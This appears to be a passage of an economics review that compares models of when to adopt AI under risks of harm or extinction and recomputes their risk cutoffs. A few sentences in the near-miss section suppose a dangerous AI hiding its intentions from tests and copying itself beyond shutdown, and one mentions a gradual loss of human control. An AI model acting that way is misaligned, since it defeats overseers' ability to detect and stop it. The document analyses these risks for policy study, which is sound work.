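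| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 25% | 25% |
| From tests or time | 25% | 14% |
| From use | 40% | 14% for full adoption, 29% for partial adoption |

Reversibility matters because information about harm is most useful to a society that can still act on it. When adoption is reversible, learning from use raises the acceptable probability from 25% to 40%. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic society that would have adopted AI everywhere should hold back, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A slightly pessimistic society that would have rejected AI should adopt it in part to find out whether to expand.

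Two of the limits in Gans's January 2024 draft don't follow from the model's own payoffs. The limit for reversible adoption has a minus sign where the payoffs imply a plus, so it gives 67% in this example instead of 40%. At a 50% probability of harm, which the draft's limit would allow, society would lose 1 in the first year and gain only 0.5 in the second. The limit for partial adoption gives 33% instead of 29%, because the derivation omits the condition that a trial must be better than no trial. These slips don't affect the direction of the results, and the published version (Gans 2025) reaches the same main conclusion.

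### Small trials

In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society that uses AI. A trial on 5% of society would detect a real harm only 5% of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability of harm from 30% to 28.9%. This is why, when adoption is reversible, the optimal policy in the model is either full adoption or none.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users reveal the most. In the example, if a trial on 5% of users revealed as much as full adoption, it would lose 0.01 in the first year and gain 0.7 in the second, for a total of 0.69. That is nearly as good as a free laboratory test and much better than the 0.5 from adopting AI everywhere. So if small trials are informative, most of the conflict between delaying and adopting disappears. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article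 for general readers, Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that regulators allow immediate release when the expected harm is low, and otherwise require a limited trial before deciding on wider release. They prefer this to taxing harm because developers who are more optimistic than the public would expect to pay too little tax. Their example of a trial is Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

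If release is irreversible, their model drops trials, and the regulator either permits or forbids the technology. This seems too strong. In Gans's irreversible case, a trial can still be worthwhile because the part of society that hasn't adopted AI remains free to refuse it.

Some harms may also appear only after years of use, and a small trial can't reveal them sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo account for this by letting a firm learn both from scaling up a technology and from waiting. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result, whatever the firm learns privately, by capping how fast the firm may scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, a firm that goes slower than the cap has seen a reason for caution, and society benefits too. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), pairs a tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments,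 and warns that without such a limit the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. These results support adjustable speed caps and hard limits on experiments, but they don't establish what speed is safe.

Making AI safe enough may also take longer than a regulator can wait. In one of Li Gan's scenarios, the final AI model's danger is 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17 months, even if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to it. Development must finish within 30 months, so the regulator can't enforce both the deadline and the danger limit if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

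### When the harm is extinction

Neither of the original models was designed to study extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman set their 20% risk of disaster by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to include lesser harms. But in their model, society survives the disaster, notices it and switches some sectors back. Gans's argument concerns harms such as misinformation, disruption to education and job losses, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper.

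If AI might cause sudden extinction, the argument for adopting it early in order to learn fails, because nobody would be left to act on the discovery that it is lethal. The argument for testing first becomes stronger. Suppose that a year of life is worth 6 without AI and 7 with it. That gain of 1 is the most that unlimited wealth can add in Jones's formula with γ = 2. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as society uses it. Launching without a test is worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 a year on average, which is less than 6, so society shouldn't do it. With a perfect laboratory test, society would launch only if AI were safe, and each year after the test would be worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7 on average.

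Survivors can still learn something if the danger is spread over many years. Acemoglu and Lensman's starting numbers, a 20% chance of a disaster that strikes at 5% a year, amount to a danger of 1% in the first year. That is also the hazard behind Jones's one-in-three result, where it stays constant. If we treat the disaster as extinction and let survivors update their beliefs, the hazard falls quickly enough that with log utility they should never switch AI off, and the total risk is 20% instead of 33%. With γ = 2, AI runs for about 7 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk rises from 4.4% to 6.1%. (Both results apply Jones's stopping rule to the falling hazard.)

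This reasoning requires AI to remain equally dangerous as it becomes more capable. If each new generation brings a danger of its own, surviving the last one is little evidence that the next is safe. That weakens Koh and Sanguanmoo's remark that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight. Their reasons are that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that scaling them up has taught people a great deal. The lessons may be real, but the absence of a disaster is weak evidence about extinction. Even if the danger were constant, three years without a disaster would lower Acemoglu and Lensman's 20% only to about 18%.

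### What near misses and tests would have to show

Learning by use could work for extinction risk if dangerous AI usually gave a warning first. In the example with values of 6 and 7, suppose a lethal AI causes a near miss with probability w before it can kill everyone, and society then withdraws it safely. Launching is worth 4.9 + 0.3 × w × 6, which exceeds 6, the value without AI, only if w is above 61%. If the chance that AI is lethal is 20% instead of 30%, w must be above 33%. Nobody has measured w, and an AI capable of killing everyone might avoid revealing itself in a failed attempt.

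*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists events that might serve as warnings, including a small disaster, an AI that slowly accumulates resources, and an AI that tries and fails to cause harm. It also suggests creating warnings in controlled settings. These controlled demonstrations are the closest thing to lab learning for this kind of danger, since they could reveal a system's harmful intentions without giving it the means to act on them. But like the tests in Bostrom's model, they may reveal nothing if a dangerous system recognises them.

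The evidence must also apply to later systems. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that adopt AI: what a company learns from using one system early may be worth little once it replaces that system. To be useful evidence about extinction risk, a near miss would have to reveal a cause that more capable systems share. A fault that engineers can fix in one model would justify much less caution about the next, and the absence of such a fault would give little reassurance.

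Society also has to be able to respond to warnings. A near miss is of little use if the AI has already copied itself to computers that nobody can shut down. And rival developers may not slow down even if they can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. A warning that makes disaster look worse then gives neither a reason to let the other win, so it doesn't slow the race unless it also changes the rewards. Equal harm is plausible for extinction, but less so for a smaller accident, which could ruin the company responsible and leave its rivals unharmed.

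Finally, some routes to permanent loss may include no near miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates existential outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. In the gradual case, people could keep adopting AI because no step so far had caused a disaster, and a planner who treated each year without a disaster as evidence of safety would become more confident while the danger grew.

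## Running the models on one another's numbers

The models differ in so many inputs that comparing their recommendations does little to explain why they disagree. The table lists the input values behind each model's best-known recommendation. Rates are yearly, and a dash means the model has no such input.

| Model | Choice | Utility | Growth without AI → with AI | Danger from AI | Death rate without AI → with AI | Discount rate | Who counts | Standing risk | Verdict |
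|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, first model | How long to run AI | γ = 2, v = 6 | 0 → 10% | 1% or 2% a year | – | Drops out | Constant population | – | Run for 4.5 years at 1%, never at 2% |
| Jones, second model | Launch or never | γ = 2, v = 6 | 2% → 10% | One-off | 1% → 1% or 0.5% | 1%, net of births | Everyone, including people born later | – | Launch below 4.9%, or 29.0% if deaths halve |
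| Bostrom, simplest case | Launch or never | Years of life | – | One-off | 1/40 → 1/1,400 | 0 | People now alive | – | Launch below 97.1% |
| Bostrom, timing model | When to launch | Years of life, γ = 0.26, quality doubles | – | One-off, falling 10% a year from 50% | 1/40 → 1/1,400 | 3% | People now alive | – | Wait 8.4 years |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2026 | Build or not | γ = 1.5, v ≈ 430 | 1.75% → 30% | One-off | – | 3% | Average welfare, or total welfare with an adjusted discount rate | – | Build below 0.28% |
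| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024 | How fast to grow, how much to give up for safety | γ = 1.5 | 2%, not split by AI | – | – | 2% | All generations | 0.1% today | Faster growth usually lowers total risk |
| Jones, spending paper | How much to spend on safety | γ = 2, a life worth 180 years' consumption | – | One-off 1%, reduced by spending | – | 1% | People now alive | – | 15.8% of GDP a year, or nothing once the full cost counts |
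| Acemoglu and Lensman | When each sector adopts | Risk-neutral | 2% → 2.6% or 3.8% | 20% chance of a disaster short of extinction | – | 4% | – | – | Adopt over about 40 to 60 years |
| Gan | Whether a danger ceiling and a deadline can both hold | Square root of services | – | 75% over a full-speed takeoff | – | Risk not discounted | Customers | – | Safety research first, which can cut the risk to 8% |

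The comparison leaves out Gans's model and Koh and Sanguanmoo's because they produce general rules rather than a recommendation based on one set of numbers. It also leaves out the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which predicts what firms will do and makes no recommendation.

The dashes, which mark quantities a model leaves out, are assumptions too. Growiec and Prettner's model has no death rates, so AI can't lengthen anyone's life in it. Bostrom's model leaves out consumption, so the wealth AI creates matters only if someone enters it as a better quality of life.

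Only three rows give the same measure, the highest one-off risk at which launching beats never launching: Jones's second model, Bostrom's simplest case, and Growiec and Prettner's model. As the opening audit found, different values for a year of life explain most of the gap between Jones and Growiec and Prettner. The much wider gap between Jones's 4.9% and Bostrom's 97% still needs explaining.

### From 4.9% to 97%

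Jones's second formula can take Bostrom's inputs one at a time. With γ = 2 and v = 6, welfare per person is

7/r − 1/(r + g),

where g is growth and r is the effective discount rate, made up of ρ − b (the discount rate minus the birth rate) and the death rate. Growth stays at 2% without AI and 10% with it throughout. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above.

| Change | r without AI | r with AI | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Cutoff |
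|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Jones's inputs) | 2% | 2% | 350 − 25 = 325 | 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Death rate with AI falls to 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 325 | 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0 | 29.0% |
| Death rate with AI falls to 1/1,400 | 2% | 1.07% | 325 | 653.3 − 9.0 = 644.3 | 49.6% |
| Death rate without AI rises to 1/40 | 3.5% | 1.07% | 200 − 18.2 = 181.8 | 644.3 | 71.8% |
| ρ − b falls from 1% to 0 | 2.5% | 0.07% | 280 − 22.2 = 257.8 | 9,800 − 9.9 = 9,790.1 | 97.4% |

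Jones makes the first change himself, and the second brings life expectancy with AI the rest of the way to Bostrom's 1,400 years. Raising the annual death rate without AI to 1/40 then reduces the life that people would lose in a failed launch from 100 years to 40. The last change, removing the discount rate, raises welfare without AI by about 40% but multiplies welfare with AI by 15, because even a 1% rate makes most of the years in a 1,400-year life almost worthless.

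The last row is slightly above Bostrom's 97.1% because Jones's formula still includes growth. If growth is zero in both worlds, every year is worth 6, and the cutoff is 1 − (6 × 40)/(6 × 1,400), which is Bostrom's 97.1%. The 6 cancels, so any other value of a year of life gives the same cutoff. Bostrom's simplest case is therefore a special case of Jones's formula, even though Jones's paper seems to be about consumption and Bostrom's about lifespans.

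We can check how little the other inputs matter at the end of this walk by changing each of them at both ends.

| Change | At Jones's inputs | At Bostrom's lifespans, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 97.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 97.2% |
| Log utility | 36% | 99.9% |
| A year of life worth 15 years' consumption | 2.1% | 97.2% |
| A year of life worth 47,000 years' consumption | 0.0007% | 97.1% |
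| AI adds no growth | 0 | 97.4% |

(All calculated from the same model, one change at a time.)

In the left column, AI's extra growth is the only reason to launch. In the right column, removing that growth lowers the cutoff by about 0.01 of a percentage point. The value of life implied by Growiec and Prettner's γ = 2 case makes Jones's planner refuse almost any risk, but it barely changes the result once AI adds 1,360 years to a life. The gap between 4.9% and 97% therefore comes from mortality and discounting, not from curvature or growth. The hazard can't explain the gap either, because each paper solves for the acceptable risk instead of assuming one.

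The difference in whose welfare counts doesn't explain the gap either, at least in this formula. Bostrom counts only people now alive, which corresponds to a birth rate of zero. But as shown earlier, Jones's 1% also fits such a planner, so the two planners could care about the same people and still be 92 points apart.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* summarises Jones's result in much the same way: explosive growth justifies the existential risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect large gains in life expectancy. The calculations support both exceptions, but "only" is too strong. With γ = 2 and no gain in lifespan, launching is still worthwhile if the risk is below 4.9%, and many published estimates are lower.

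The size of the gap also depends on which of Bostrom's numbers we use. The 97% comes from the undiscounted case, but the paper's standard setting discounts at 3%, a higher rate than Jones uses. If the last step raises ρ − b from 1% to 3% instead of lowering it to zero, the cutoff falls from 71.8% to 48%. Quoting 4.9% against 97% therefore compares Jones with a version of Bostrom's argument that doesn't discount the future.

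### Why the order matters

In the walk above, removing the discount rate raises the cutoff by 25.6 points. If we instead remove it first, before changing any death rates, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 3.5%. Welfare is then 666.7 without AI and 690.9 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 666.7/690.9 = 3.5%.

Both calculations are correct. Their difference is easiest to see with no growth, when the formula simplifies to

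cutoff = (death rate without AI − death rate with AI) ÷ (ρ − b + death rate without AI).

The discount rate appears only in the denominator. If AI doesn't change the death rate, the numerator is zero, and no discount rate can make launching worthwhile. If AI lowers the death rate, a lower discount rate makes the same gain count for more. With growth, a lower discount rate also has the small opposite effect seen in Jones's second model.

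*The Paradox of Doom (2025)* explains why these inputs are so closely linked. Building on Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model, in which people face the same chance of death at every age, it notes that mortality alone can make a planner discount the future exponentially, and that extinction risk has the same effect. The death rate and the discount rate are therefore parts of one number, so the effect of changing one depends on how large the other is.

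The next table gives the cutoff for every combination of the three changes, so readers can follow the effect of making them in any order. It treats the fall in the death rate with AI from 1% to 1/1,400 as a single change.

| Death rates taken from Bostrom | ρ − b = 1% | ρ − b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| With AI only | 49.6% | 93.2% |
| Without AI only | 46.8% | 62.7% |
| Both | 71.8% | 97.4% |

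There are six possible orders. The contribution of each change, in percentage points, varies widely among them.

| Change | Smallest | Largest | Average over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate with AI | 25.0 | 89.7 | 45.6 |
| Death rate without AI | 4.2 | 59.2 | 28.9 |
| Discounting | −1.4 | 43.6 | 18.0 |

The averages add up to the full gap of 92.5 points, unlike the figures in the "smallest" and "largest" columns. Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value. It removes the arbitrary choice of order, but the result still depends on other choices.

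One is how to group the inputs. Changing the death rate without AI to 1/40 while leaving the rate with AI at 1% assumes that AI would add 60 years to everyone's life, which neither paper proposes. It makes more sense to change both death rates together, as one assumption about lifespans. Lifespans and discounting can then be changed in only two orders. Depending on the order, lifespans contribute 67 or 94 points, for an average of 80, and discounting contributes −1 or 26, for an average of 12. Grouping the death rates lowers the average for discounting from 18 to 12, even though the models are the same.

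The ranking also depends on the scale. Near 100%, a difference of a point or two in the cutoff can correspond to a large difference in attitude to risk. At Bostrom's lifespans, switching from γ = 2 to log utility raises the cutoff by only 2.5 points, but it lowers the chance of survival that a planner requires from 2.6% to 0.13%, a factor of 20. Over the whole walk, the required chance falls from 95.1% to 2.6%, a factor of 36. Averaged over the six orders, the death rate with AI accounts for a factor of 5.2, discounting for 3.25, and the death rate without AI for 2.15, so discounting ranks second on this scale instead of third.

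An account of the gap should therefore give the starting point, the end point and the range as well as any average. For these two papers, lifespans explain between 67 and 94 of the 92.5 points, and discounting explains the rest, which may be slightly negative. Saying that discounting is "responsible for 28% of the difference" is meaningless without specifying the order in which the two assumptions were changed, because the figure is true of only one order.

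Growiec and Prettner's own tables provide a check on the sign of the first step. They write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, and their tables show this for log utility. But with γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the acceptable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. With γ = 2, it falls by more than four-fifths. As in Jones's model, patience makes a planner with bounded utility more cautious when AI brings only wealth.

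### Two more exchanges

Growiec and Prettner say their results are robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. For γ = 1.5, they vary growth with AI from 5% to 40% and the discount rate from 0.2% to 5%, and the acceptable immediate risk stays between 0.05% and 0.30% in all 20 combinations. But none of these tests varies mortality, the input that matters most in the comparison above.

Suppose their 3% discount rate includes an ordinary death rate of 1%, and AI halves that death rate. The effective discount rate with AI is then 2.5%. This raises the cutoff in their formula from 0.28% to 16.9% for γ = 1.5, and from 0.00115% to 16.7% for γ = 2. The planner still values a year of life at hundreds or thousands of years' consumption, but no longer refuses AI, because that extreme value applies to the years of life AI adds as well as to those extinction would destroy.

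This exchange works only if the planner counts longer lives as a gain. Growiec and Prettner's basic welfare function averages over the people alive at each moment, so living longer adds nothing to welfare unless it also changes the discount rate. They allow for total welfare by subtracting population growth from the discount rate, but they assume that AI doesn't affect that growth.

They do consider AI that reduces dangers unrelated to itself. They treat Jones's lower mortality as equivalent to a lower background risk of extinction, and agree that either would favour building AI. But they argue that the background risk is too small to matter much compared with the risk from AI. That argument is reasonable for asteroids, and perhaps for pandemics, but not for ordinary deaths. Removing an extinction hazard of one in 10,000 a year would raise their 0.28% cutoff only to about 0.6%. Halving a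 1% death rate removes a hazard 50 times as large, so it raises the cutoff to 16.9%.

Jones's utility function can also be used to test Bostrom's assumption that life after AI is twice as good. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life by only a sixth, from 6 to 7. With log utility, wealth could double that value, but only once consumption had grown about 400-fold, which takes 60 years at 10% growth.

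If Bostrom's waiting rule assumes that life immediately becomes a sixth better, instead of twice as good, the best wait lengthens from 6.7 years to 9.8 and the risk at launch falls from 24.7% to 17.9%. These figures assume 3% discounting, a 50% initial risk, 10% safety progress and no curvature. Better health, more free time or less suffering could still make life twice as good. But someone who uses γ = 2 to argue that wealth adds little to welfare can't also cite wealth as the reason for the doubling.

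### Curvature over life-years is not curvature over consumption

Some inputs can't be exchanged between two papers even though they have the same name or units. The worst case is the symbol γ, which applies to consumption in Jones's models and to years of life in Bostrom's.

Swapping the two values of γ produces nonsense in both directions. Jones's γ = 2 makes immediate death infinitely bad in Bostrom's formula, so the cutoff falls from 97% to zero. Applying Bostrom's γ = 0.26 to consumption in Jones's second model makes welfare with 10% growth infinite, so the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 100%. Neither result shows that Bostrom is reckless or that Jones is timid.

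The 0.26 has a mild effect when used for its proper purpose. It lowers Bostrom's undiscounted cutoff from 97.1% to 92.8%, because a life 35 times as long is then worth only about 14 times as much. An appendix to the paper also uses an exponential utility function over life-years. With a 50% initial risk and 10% safety progress, that function gives a wait of 7.4 years, compared with 8.4 for the standard function and 6.7 with no curvature. The choice of function therefore changes the wait by about a year in this case, provided the function describes only attitudes to longer life.

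In Gan's model, the curvature of utility describes how much customers dislike interruptions in service. They value AI services by the square root of the amount they receive each month, which is CRRA utility with γ = 0.5. The model puts no value on their survival, and Gan reports lost services and the chance of catastrophe without converting one into the other, so the model doesn't provide a risk cutoff. The 8% in the table is the risk that remains under one policy, not a level that Gan judges acceptable.

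### Annual hazards and one-off risks

Published summaries sometimes confuse the annual risk in Jones's first model with the one-off risk in his second. Bostrom's note on earlier work describes Jones's planner as choosing how long to run AI under a constant annual risk, and then says that lower mortality greatly raises the cumulative risk the planner would tolerate. The annual risk belongs to the first model, but the mortality result comes from the second, where people face the risk once. Growiec and Prettner distinguish their work from Jones's by saying that he treats AI as a one-off risk, which overlooks the risk in every year of use in his first model.

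Converting a risk figure from one model to another requires specifying how long the danger lasts and whether society can end it. Suppose that launching AI in Jones's second model brings a permanent annual hazard instead of a single risk. The hazard adds to the discount rate after launch. With γ = 2, 10% growth and no gain in lifespan, launching breaks even at a hazard of 0.10% a year, so for this planner that permanent hazard is as bad as a one-time risk of 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even hazard is 0.60% a year, equivalent to a one-time risk of 29%.

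These hazards are far below the 1.67% a year at which starting AI is still worthwhile in Jones's first model. The models don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions. Society can switch AI off and keep the wealth in the first model, but can never switch it off in the converted second model. Without AI, the economy would stagnate in the first model, while consumption would grow by 2% a year in the second.

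Quoting percentages from another paper can introduce errors even when both papers use the same kind of percentage. The text accompanying Growiec and Prettner's table gives the acceptable one-off risk for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028%. The table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and their discussion uses that figure. A comparison that used 0.0028% would understate the risk their planner accepts by a factor of 100.

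### A spending share is not a cutoff

Jones's spending paper calculates the best share of GDP to spend on safety, whereas a risk cutoff is the highest acceptable probability of extinction. A result of 15.8% in that paper therefore doesn't mean that society should accept a 15.8% chance of extinction. If safety spending became useless, the best share would fall to zero, but the highest acceptable risk wouldn't change.

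We can translate a risk into a share of consumption only within a particular model. In Jones's second model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, a 1% one-off risk lowers welfare as much as giving up 29% of consumption in every year after launch. With log utility, the same risk is equivalent to losing about 10% of consumption. With γ = 2, a 4.9% risk is equivalent to losing two-thirds of consumption, which cancels the entire gain from faster growth.

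These shares are the most people would pay to remove the whole risk with certainty. Growiec and Prettner's 87.5% is a share of this kind, for a 10% risk and log utility. Jones's 15.8% is the best share to spend for ten years when spending removes only part of the risk. The fivefold gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure a difference in the value placed on safety. Comparing them would require the same risk, payment period and effect of spending in both models, and Growiec and Prettner's model has no input for the effect of spending.
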